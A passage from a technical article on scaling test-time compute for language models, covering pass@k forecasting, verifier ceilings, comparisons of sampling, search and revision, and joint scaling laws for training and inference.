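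Their own method instead estimates how difficulty is spread across problems. It assumes that the success rates p follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The method picks the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. Near zero, the density behaves like p^(α−1), so α is the exponent of the power law at large k.

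The spread of p across problems matters a lot, even when two benchmarks have the same average accuracy. The average p is 25% with α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, and also with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, but in the second case most problems are either very easy or nearly impossible.

| Attempts | α = 0.5, β = 1.5 | α = 0.1, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 89% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 70% |

Kazdan and colleagues also changed how they divide attempts among problems. Whether p is 0.25 or 0.75 makes no difference to pass@1,000, so extra attempts on easy problems are mostly wasted. Each new attempt therefore goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. This gives problems different numbers of attempts, which the fit can handle but the straight-line method cannot.

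They tested the method on MATH, CodeContests and a set of jailbreaking prompts, comparing its predictions with the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. The predictions were more accurate than those from the straight line or from an earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which also fits a distribution but first sorts the success rates into bins and tends to predict too little coverage. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was more than ten times lower.

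However, the straight line may be a weak baseline. Iyengar compared a similar difficulty-based method with Brown and colleagues' curve, which can't go above 100%. Both used 32 attempts per problem to predict coverage at up to 8,192 attempts on MATH and CodeContests. The curve was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the difficulty-based method by 3.3. So a simple curve can predict coverage well if it has a sensible shape and is fitted to enough attempts.

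No method can predict much about problems so hard that the data contain no successes. Even 10,000 attempts are too few to reliably measure a p below about one in ten thousand, so Kazdan and colleagues couldn't test predictions that depend on rarer successes. They note that AI companies need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts. Their method also assumes that p stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to systems that learn from failed attempts or use a verifier to guide a search.

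### Predicting coverage from training compute

All of this requires a finished model to sample from. A developer who is still choosing how much to train would like to predict pass@k in advance, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested whether training compute is enough to do it. They used saved copies of eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering about five orders of magnitude of training compute. For each k they fitted

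−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α,

where C is training compute and the other three numbers depend on k. (This α is unrelated to the one in the Beta distribution.)

On GSM8K, the floor E₀ fell from about 2 with one attempt to almost zero with 100, and the exponent α rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. Ten times as much training compute therefore removes about 24% of the part above the floor when the model gets one attempt, and about 58% when it gets 10,000. Extra training and extra attempts seem to reinforce each other here, at least on this logarithmic scale. On MATH, which is harder, the exponent reached 0.58 with 10,000 attempts, but a floor of 0.45 remained.

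These floors probably describe the Pythia models and their training recipe more than they describe GSM8K. Taken literally, a floor of 2 with one attempt would mean that no amount of training could raise accuracy above e^(−2), or about 14%. Yet in Brown and colleagues' data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had different training data and further training on instructions, solved 84 of 128 GSM8K problems at least three-quarters of the time.

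The law predicted well only over short ranges of training compute. The researchers fitted it to models trained with less compute and used it to predict the results of the model trained with the most, 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. For k = 1 and k = 100 attempts, the fit had to include models within about two orders of magnitude of that compute, and the error in −log(pass@k) then settled at around 10%. For k = 10,000, it had to include models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. A version that used parameters and training tokens separately fitted the existing models better but didn't clearly improve the forecasts.

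Another predictor, the probability each model gave to the written solutions that benchmarks often include, was more stable. On GSM8K, the fitted relationship between this probability and pass@k hardly changed even when the researchers used only models that took about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. On MATH, it was stable across only about two orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were no more accurate overall. It is unclear whether these results hold outside Pythia, the only public model family the researchers found with enough saved copies and known training data.

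### Finding an answer and picking it out

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere among the k attempts. A user who receives 10,000 answers to one question, one of them correct, hasn't gained much. Something has to pick it out, so the success rate a user sees is

coverage × probability of choosing a correct answer, given that there is one.

For formal proofs, a proof checker selects the answer, so the second factor is essentially 1. Most other work has no such tool. A common substitute is *majority voting*, which takes the most frequent final answer. Brown and colleagues tested this on MATH and GSM8K, along with selection by a *reward model*, a separate model trained to score answers, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's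 coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best improvement from any of the three selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

It's easy to see why voting stops helping. Suppose that on some problem the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. With a few attempts, the right answer might win by luck. As the number of attempts grows, the counts settle towards 20% and 30%, and the wrong answer wins almost every time, even though there are now thousands of correct answers in the pile. Voting therefore levels off at the share of problems where the right answer is the model's single most likely answer. Extra attempts make the vote more reliable about what the model usually answers, but they can't change what that is. (Voting also needs answers that are easy to compare, so it isn't much use for programs or essays.)

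The reward model's failure is more avoidable, because a correct solution may contain signs that it's correct. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right final answer. Over 90% used valid reasoning, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved. A better verifier, meaning anything that judges whether an answer is right, could have used that reasoning as evidence.

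### The ceiling from an imperfect verifier

Unit tests only partly solve the problem for software. A program can run them on each attempt and keep trying until one passes, but they check only some inputs, so wrong code can pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that these false passes put a ceiling on accuracy that no amount of inference compute can raise.

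Say that the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then produces an accepted correct answer with probability tp and an accepted wrong one with probability f(1 − p). If the system returns the first accepted answer, more attempts make it more likely to return something, but the chance that what it returns is correct stays at

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

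This is the verifier's *precision* on that problem, and it is the ceiling. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100%. Otherwise it depends on p and is lowest on the hard problems, which extra attempts are supposed to help with.

Stroebl and colleagues give rough figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. About 58% of the tasks are easy for the model, with a probability p = 0.87 that a single sample is correct, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. This limits the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach to 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones.

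| Attempts allowed | At least one correct program | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | 79% | 70% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 71% | 28% |
| No limit | 100% | 72% | 28% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first five attempts. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy in this example is to stop after two attempts and return nothing if neither passes. If the harm is ten times as large as the good, the model shouldn't attempt the tasks at all.

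The full experiments show the same pattern. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that passed the original tests and checked them against much larger hidden test sets. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and for several models the accuracy among passing programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Those models can't catch up with GPT-4o by resampling against the same tests, however many attempts they make. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. When the harm was set lower, the best number varied a lot, and for the Code Llama models it could be much higher.

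Iyengar reports that on HumanEval, stronger models' wrong programs pass the tests more often, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 3% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong, because it writes many more wrong programs. A developer who switches models should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again.

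Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that on 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the dataset lists as correct. This is usually less harmful than accepting incorrect programs, because another attempt may still pass. It makes a problem unsolvable by repeated sampling only if the tests reject every correct solution the model can write.

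The ceiling argument is sound, but the height of the ceiling depends on the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues note that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect, so better tests would raise the ceiling. For tasks with no tests, the ceiling depends on whether a good enough verifier can be built from other models.

### Combining weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called Weaver to do this. It combines 33 openly available models, some of them reward models and others general language models prompted to act as judges. Each is unreliable alone, and their quality varies so much that a plain average of their scores gives the bad ones too much weight. Weighting them properly would normally take a large set of answers already marked right or wrong.

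Weaver needs marked answers for only about 1% of the questions. It turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes and discards the least useful verifiers. It then estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. This works because two verifiers that make independent mistakes agree more often than chance mainly when both tend to be right, so Weaver can infer each one's accuracy from the pattern of agreement across all pairs. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and returns the most probable one.

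The researchers drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Benchmark | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
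| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver closed almost four-fifths of the gap between majority voting and coverage. This is strong evidence against the claim that selection always stops improving early. Weaver also has a limit, so the result doesn't refute Stroebl and colleagues' argument, but it shows that the limit can be much higher than simple methods suggest.

Weaver uses a lot of compute because over 30 models have to read every answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced this by training a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's scores, which kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%. They trained and tested this small model on questions from the same benchmark, so a developer would probably need a new model for each kind of task.

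It's less clear how well the approach transfers. Iyengar took Weaver scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released for answers from an older model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and picked the highest-scoring answer to each question. On MATH-500, this gave 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 attempts, against about 81% when language models judged the answers. On a larger set of GPQA science questions, it reached about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from asking one randomly chosen judge. Picking the top score also limits accuracy, because with many attempts the result depends entirely on whether the very highest-scoring answers are correct, and a few wrong answers with top scores can do more damage than many with middling scores.

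Verifiers also make some of the same mistakes, which weakens the assumption that their mistakes are independent. Of 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers in Iyengar's data, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one changed the success rate on MATH-500 by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, it added 4.8 points with 64 attempts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a different difficulty on AIMO 2024, a very hard set of mathematics problems, where correct answers were so rare that they were hard to identify with Weaver.

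Forecasting the benefit of extra attempts requires measuring the verifier's mistakes as well as the model's success rates. In one of Iyengar's tests, a simulated verifier sometimes accepted wrong answers. A power law fitted to the first 32 attempts per problem kept predicting improvement after the real success rate had levelled off, and its average error up to 8,192 attempts was 7.6 percentage points. A formula that included the verifier's error rates had an average error of 1.9 points. With the real CodeContests tests, which rarely accept a wrong program, the two errors were much closer, at 2.8 points for the power law and 2.1 for the formula.

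## Choosing how to spend a fixed budget per question

A model can use the same amount of extra compute on a question to draw many independent answers, write one answer with much longer reasoning, revise an answer over several rounds, or run a search that drops weak partial answers before they are finished. These methods fail for different reasons, so a developer who picks the wrong one can use a lot of compute without getting better answers.

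### What each method costs and when it should win

Writing k independent answers takes k times the compute of writing one, plus the compute needed to choose among them. Writing several answers should be the better choice when the model sometimes succeeds and recognising a right answer takes little compute. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once only very hard problems are left, further progress has to come from putting more compute into each answer.

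Longer reasoning takes about 2N FLOP per extra token and needs no verifier. It should work best on problems where each step builds on the last, provided the model has learned to use the extra length. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that it follows only one line of reasoning, so a model that starts from a misunderstanding has to correct it along the way. Long reasoning is also slow, because a model generates its tokens one after another, while separate answers can be generated in parallel. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting over separate answers on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but majority voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. The better choice can therefore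 depend on whether the budget is in FLOP or in seconds.

In revision, the model criticises its answer and writes a new one. If the critique is as long as the answer, one round takes about as much compute as two more answers, plus some for rereading. Revision should win when first answers tend to be nearly right, but it can also spoil good ones. Suppose that a share p of first answers is correct, and that revision repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − p)r − pd, so revision helps only if

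p < r/(r + d),

as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* A model that repairs 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones gains from revision only if its accuracy starts below 67%.

Tree search uses a verifier to score partial answers and continues only the promising ones. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A whole solution is then right 11% of the time, and two independent solutions give a 20% chance that at least one is right. If the model instead writes two versions of each step, and a perfect verifier keeps a correct version whenever there is one, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole solution 66% of the time. This uses about as many tokens as two independent solutions, whereas independent sampling would need about ten solutions to match the 66%.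 However, if the verifier picks the right version only three times in four when the two differ, the 66% falls to 28%. If it picks at random, search is no better than writing one answer. Search should therefore do better than independent sampling when the verifier is good at judging unfinished work and the model rarely writes a fully correct solution in one attempt.

### How the best method changes with difficulty

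In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early comparison on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned one model to revise answers and another to serve as a *process reward model*, a verifier that scores each step of a solution.

To estimate difficulty, the researchers had the model answer each question 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five equal groups by success rate. Measuring the success rate requires knowing the right answers, which a developer won't have once the model is in use, so they also tried sorting by the verifier's average score on the same samples. For each group, they found the method that did best on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

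The baseline was *best-of-N*, which draws N complete answers and uses the verifier's scores to choose one. The main alternative was *beam search*. In the version used for the comparison by difficulty, the model writes N first steps, the verifier keeps the best-scoring quarter, and the model writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are finished. Beam search did much better on small budgets but often did worse on large ones, because it selected text that the verifier scored too highly, such as repetitive steps or solutions only one or two steps long. On the two easiest groups of questions, increasing the budget for beam search lowered accuracy. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest group no method made much progress.

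Prompting an ordinary model to correct itself had mostly failed, so Snell and colleagues trained the model to revise, using sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Because it had never seen a correct answer that needed no change, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. At that rate, a model that repairs 10% of its wrong answers improves its accuracy only if it starts below 21%. The researchers therefore chose the final answer from the whole chain of revisions, by a vote or with a verifier. With this method, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went to a single chain, and harder ones when it was split among several.

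Matching the method to the question's difficulty cut compute by up to a factor of four compared with best-of-N. With revisions, 64 answers outperformed 256 independent ones, and with search, 16 nearly outperformed 64. These figures leave out the 2,048 answers used to estimate each question's difficulty, which is eight times the largest search budget. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly. Without a predictor that takes little compute, a developer can apply the result to a category of questions tested in advance, but not to a single new question.

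### Extra inference against a model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues then asked whether extra inference could replace a larger model. They compared their small model, using the best method for each difficulty group, with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave one answer to each question. Both models had the same total compute for training and inference.

The amount of extra inference this allows follows from the cost formulas. Call the number of pretraining tokens D and the number of inference tokens T, counting one ordinary answer per question. A model M times larger, trained on the same text, takes M(6ND + 2NT) FLOP in total. The small model takes 6ND to train, so it can use the rest on inference. Dividing that by 2NT shows how many times more inference it can afford:

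M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R = T/D.

The three values of R that they tested give very different allowances when M is 14.

| R | Inference compute ÷ training compute, with one answer per question | Extra inference the small model can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.05 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 0.26 | 63 times |
| 22 | 7.3 | 16 times |

If people rarely use the model, the training compute saved is large compared with the compute used for inference, and each question can have hundreds of times more compute. If they use it heavily, the same saving is spread over far more questions, and the multiple falls towards 14, where the smaller model only matches the larger model's inference compute. The assumed value of R can therefore determine the result of the comparison before anyone runs an experiment.

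Extra inference generally worked better than pretraining on easy questions, and at low R it also worked better on many questions of medium difficulty. Pretraining was usually better on the hardest questions, which the small model could rarely solve, and as R rose it became better on easier questions too.

The comparison somewhat favored the small model. The larger one answered only once, without sampling or a verifier, although it might have benefited from them too. Snell and colleagues also used all the extra training compute to add parameters, whereas compute-optimal training would have increased both parameters and training text.

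### Smaller models with tree search

In *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), Wu, Sun and colleagues asked which model size and method give the best accuracy for a fixed inference budget, ignoring training compute. They introduced REBASE, a tree search that sets a total number of continuations for each stage and gives more of them to partial solutions with higher scores. Weaker partial solutions can still get a few, which keeps some variety in the search. REBASE also avoids the main source of computation in *Monte Carlo tree search*, an older method that generates many continuations just to estimate how promising a step is. In their tests, REBASE did better than plain sampling with much less compute, while Monte Carlo tree search did worse than sampling at every budget.

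| Model | Sampling on MATH-500 | REBASE on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% with 8.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 45.0% with 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% with 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% with 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% with 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% with 7.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The gains came mostly from harder problems, which agrees with Snell and colleagues' results for beam search.

Wu and colleagues also report that Llemma-7B matched Llemma-34B with about half the compute. This claim is weaker because a 34-billion-parameter reward model scored the solutions in every experiment, and the published totals seem to leave out its compute. The totals match what the solver alone would need to write about 280 tokens per sampled solution. Reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, so scoring raises the compute per token from 7 units to 41 for the small solver and from 34 to 68 for the large one.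 If the small solver uses half as much compute as the large one before scoring, it writes about 2.4 times as many tokens, so it uses nearly 50% more compute once scoring is included. REBASE still has an advantage over sampling, since the same reward model scored both.

The best model size also depends on the budget. With Pythia models on GSM8K, sampling a small model many times was best at small budgets, but its accuracy levelled off as the budget grew, and larger models overtook it. Wu and colleagues' fitted formula implies that with ten times the budget, the best model is about seven times larger and generates only about 1.4 times as many tokens.

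### The method depends on the verifier

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, repeated this kind of test with solvers from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven process reward models. Instead of dividing questions into equal groups by difficulty, they used fixed thresholds, counting a question as easy if the solver got it right at least half the time and hard if it succeeded less than 10% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has a success rate above 80% on over three-quarters of MATH-500 questions, so with equal groups even its middle group would contain only easy questions.

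| Solver size | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | best-of-N | beam search | beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | several separate beam searches | several separate beam searches | beam search |
| 72 billion | best-of-N | best-of-N | best-of-N |

Small solvers need help with each step, while large ones can usually get the steps right without it. But the results in the table hold only with a good verifier. With two of the reward model families, search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse than majority voting. A reward model trained on one solver's answers often scores another's incorrectly, and search repeats that error at every step.

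The result in the paper's title holds on MATH-500 but not on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition. With a budget of 512 answers per question, a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 72.2% on MATH-500, against 71.4% for one answer from the 405-billion-parameter version. On AIME 2024, it scored 10.0% against 23.3%. A 3-billion-parameter model beat the large one on both tests. Gains were smaller for stronger models. On MATH-500, the best method raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 26.0% to 66.2%, but a 72-billion-parameter model's only from 83.8% to 91.8%.

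Liu and colleagues calculated that the 3-billion-parameter model used less inference compute than the 405-billion one, at 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP against 4.25 × 10¹⁷. The first figure matches the compute a 3-billion-parameter model needs to write 256 answers of 400 tokens to each of the 500 questions, so it seems to leave out the verifier. Adding even the smallest verifier they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, would push the total past the larger model's. They also report a 100- to 1,000-fold reduction in total compute, but that total combines training compute with the inference compute for a single run through a benchmark, which amounts to assuming that R, in Snell and colleagues' terms, is close to zero.

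### Solving or verifying

A verifier can also be a language model that writes out a check of a solution before giving a verdict. Averaging several checks makes the verdict more reliable, so the budget can go to either more solutions or more checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted both. If each check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each take compute proportional to

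S(1 + λV).

Counting the compute spent on checking solutions changes the result a lot. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32 checks per solution matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each check could be twice as long as a solution, so one checked solution could take as much compute as 65 unchecked ones. At equal compute, majority voting did better on small budgets.

| Solver and test | Compute needed to match voting | Further gain from checking |
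|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times as much | 3.8%, for 128 times as much |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, for 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, for 64 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | almost double the score, for 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, for 16 times |

The MATH tests used only 128 problems, so each gain there amounts to a handful of problems. Still, the pattern held for every solver, including QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Checking is most useful on hard questions and once extra votes no longer raise accuracy. Fine-tuning the model to check cut the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16 compared with prompting alone.

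For budgets large enough to include checks, Singhi and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the best split between solutions and checks. The number of solutions should grow as C^0.57 and the number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times more compute, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks per solution. These results are for checks that use at least as much compute as a solution. A small trained scorer, like the 400-million-parameter imitation of Weaver, would make verification worthwhile at much lower budgets.

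### What budget forcing measures

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes *budget forcing*, a simple way to control how long a model reasons. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the marker that ends it, so the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the program blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", which prompts the model to continue. The best-known use of budget forcing was with s1, a model fine-tuned on just 1,000 questions with long worked reasoning. Its accuracy rose steadily with reasoning length, much as it did for OpenAI's o1, and people called this "simple test-time scaling".

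Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (a different Wu from the REBASE paper), tested the two halves separately on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. In every model whose reasoning was cut short, accuracy rose with the length allowed, whether or not the model had learned from long reasoning. Problems need solutions of different lengths, so each tighter limit forces a wrong answer on a few more of them. The accuracy curve up to a model's normal length therefore measures the harm from interrupting it.

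Adding "Wait" did much less. Adding it twice raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 15.6% to 18.9% and left r1-distill-Qwen-32B at 77.8%. Across four models, 70% to 99% of answers stayed the same after the first "Wait". After the second, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous reply word for word 87% of the time. When answers did change, they sometimes switched from right to wrong and back, and s1's accuracy began to fluctuate after the fourth "Wait". With 30 problems, one problem is worth about three points, so these tests can't rule out a small benefit.

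This is evidence against budget forcing, but not against long reasoning in general. Wu notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero became more accurate as reinforcement learning trained it to reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that training matters. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 with one answer per question. A general model of the same size without that training reached only 36.7%, even with search and a 72-billion-parameter verifier.

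### Comparisons across many models

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on AIME and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. No method was best in every case. A majority vote over as many answers as possible worked best when compute was plentiful, but when it was scarce, the best method depended on how the model had been trained to reason. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1's shorter answers were right more often than its longer ones (61% against 48%), while Qwen3-32B's longer answers were right more often than its shorter ones (45% against 22%).

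A popular shortcut is to start several answers at once and keep the first to finish. With eight answers per question on AIME 2024, QwQ-32B scored 80.0% this way, close to its 83.3% with voting, but Qwen3-32B scored 40.0%, compared with 90.0% with voting. The shortcut also saves less compute than Agarwal and colleagues' figures suggest. They list about 10,400 tokens per question for QwQ-32B, compared with 106,000 for voting, but their count seems to leave out the seven abandoned answers. The first answer finishes at about 9,600 tokens, so running all eight until then would use around 77,000.

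Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best method doesn't depend on difficulty, while Snell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues conclude that it does. These findings may not conflict, because Agarwal and colleagues tested neither revision nor any method with a verifier. Their beam search followed the model's own probabilities, so it used no outside information about which steps were correct. Widening the beam did not improve its results and often made them worse. Their result is about how to vote, and it leaves open whether verifier-guided search helps on hard questions.

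In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a comparison that counted the dollar cost of every model call, including calls to select or criticise answers. They tested five low-cost reasoning models on competition mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks in apps. The table shows the average percentage-point change relative to a single attempt.

| Task | Two answers, free selection | Three answers, model as judge | Critique and revision |
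|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App tasks | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |

(Only two models had room for revision. In mathematics the free selection was a vote, and a vote between two answers can't improve on the first. In the app tasks, where actions can't be undone, the model compared plans instead of finished attempts, and revision was a review after every two steps.)

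The loss in programming arose mostly because the judge often returned no usable choice and the system then submitted nothing. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6, with no extra compute. Running each program on the examples printed with the problem and keeping the one that passed the most gave a gain of 6.8 points and cost 12% to 49% less than using the judge. In mathematics, where there was nothing to run, the judge picked 186 correct answers out of 292 and a vote picked 182, a difference that could be chance.

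### Picking a method

These results suggest a procedure that starts with the cheapest options and adds expensive ones only if they earn their compute.

1. Decide whether the budget is in FLOP, money or seconds, and count everything against it, including verifiers, abandoned answers and any estimate of difficulty.
2. Collect typical questions with known answers, and measure the model's accuracy with one attempt and no cap on its normal reasoning.
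3. Draw perhaps 8 to 16 answers per question and measure coverage. If coverage is barely above single-attempt accuracy, more samples from this model will do little, and longer reasoning or a better model is the thing to try.
4. If coverage is much higher, try free ways of selecting an answer, such as tests or a vote. Add a judge or reward model only if it beats them at equal total cost.
5. If the verifier is good at scoring unfinished work, try tree search on the harder questions. Try revision if the measured repair and spoiling rates favour it.
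6. Plot accuracy against cost for each method, using its best settings at each cost, as *SETS* (2025) does. Pick the highest curve at the actual budget, then confirm the choice on questions that played no part in it.

Agents may work on a task for hours. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) recommends repeating the same comparison as they work, and continuing a session only while extra tokens improve the result faster than they would in a fresh attempt.

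A poor choice usually leaves signs in the results.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as the search grows | The search exploits the verifier's mistakes | Best-of-N, or a better verifier |
| Coverage rises but accuracy doesn't | Selection is the weak point | Better tests or a better verifier |
| Many final answers are blank or unusable | The selection or revision step fails | Fall back on the first complete answer |
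| Revisions repeat the old answer or switch back and forth | The model has no new information | Fresh samples, or feedback from tests |
| Accuracy rises only up to the model's normal length | The curve measures interrupted reasoning | Compare with the uncapped model |

A method that avoids these problems can still be poor value, because another model might do better with a single answer. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three answers and a judge scored 87% at 17.6 cents per question, while one answer from Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, scored 95% at 10.3 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the sampled answers cost 8.8 cents, which made them a reasonable cheaper option. In programming, a single answer from Flash scored 99% at 1.3 cents, and no amount of sampling from the other models was more accurate or cheaper.

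## Optimising model size, training tokens and samples together

The comparisons so far start from finished models. A developer who hasn't trained anything yet can choose the model and the number of samples together. In April 2026, Roberts and colleagues published scaling laws for making that choice, which they call Train-to-Test (T²) laws.

### Two budgets, one choice

The developer sets a training budget, C_train, and an inference budget, C_inf. With N parameters, D training tokens and k samples per question, the limits are

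6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf.

The second limit charges each sample for one forward pass, so C_inf is the compute available for each token position in the answer. A developer who uses both budgets in full has

D = C_train/6N and k = C_inf/2N,

which leaves only N to choose. Halving the model doubles both the training text and the number of samples, and it quadruples the number of training tokens per parameter. Overtraining isn't a separate decision here, because it follows from picking a small model.

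In their main comparison, Roberts and colleagues set C_train to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and C_inf to 2 × 10⁹ FLOP, which is enough for one forward pass of a 1-billion-parameter model. These settings give the following values for six of the model sizes they compared.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 115 billion | 3,100 | 27 |
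| 84 million | 51 billion | 600 | 12 |
| 149 million | 29 billion | 190 | 6.7 |
| 455 million | 9.4 billion | 21 | 2.2 |
| 611 million | 7.0 billion | 11 | 1.6 |
| 901 million | 4.7 billion | 5 | 1.1 |

(The formulas allow fractions of a sample, though a real system doesn't.)

### Adding samples to the loss formula

Training laws predict loss and sampling studies measure pass@k, so a joint law has to put the two on one scale. If the model writes the correct answer with probability p, its loss on that question is −log p. After k samples, the equivalent is −log(1 − (1 − p)^k), the penalty for the chance of having at least one correct answer. Roberts and colleagues average this over the questions in a task and fit it with the Chinchilla formula plus one term:

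L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

The new term is the loss added by drawing too few samples. Substituting k = C_inf/2N turns it into G(2N/C_inf)^γ, which grows with model size.

The optimum follows from the same reasoning as before. The only change is that a model 1% larger now also leaves room for 1% fewer samples, which raises the sampling term by γ percent. At the best size the gain and the losses balance:

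αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ.

Without the last term this is Chinchilla's condition. With it, the best model is smaller and trains on more text.

Oddly, a bigger inference budget moves the formula's optimum back towards Chinchilla's, because it raises k for every model and so shrinks the sampling term. In the formula, extra samples also help every model equally, however well trained it is. The Pythia results of Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is too simple. When they fitted a law in N and D separately for each k, the floor fell from 3.87 with one attempt to zero at around 300. A separate sampling term can imitate that fall, but it can't reproduce the results of their compute-only law, in which the exponent also changed with k.

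Roberts and colleagues' second model predicts accuracy directly, in two stages. They first fit the ordinary Chinchilla formula to each model's loss on a task. They then fit a Beta distribution of success rates across the questions, with a mean and a spread that depend on the model. If the distribution has parameters a and b, the expected pass@k for a whole number of samples is

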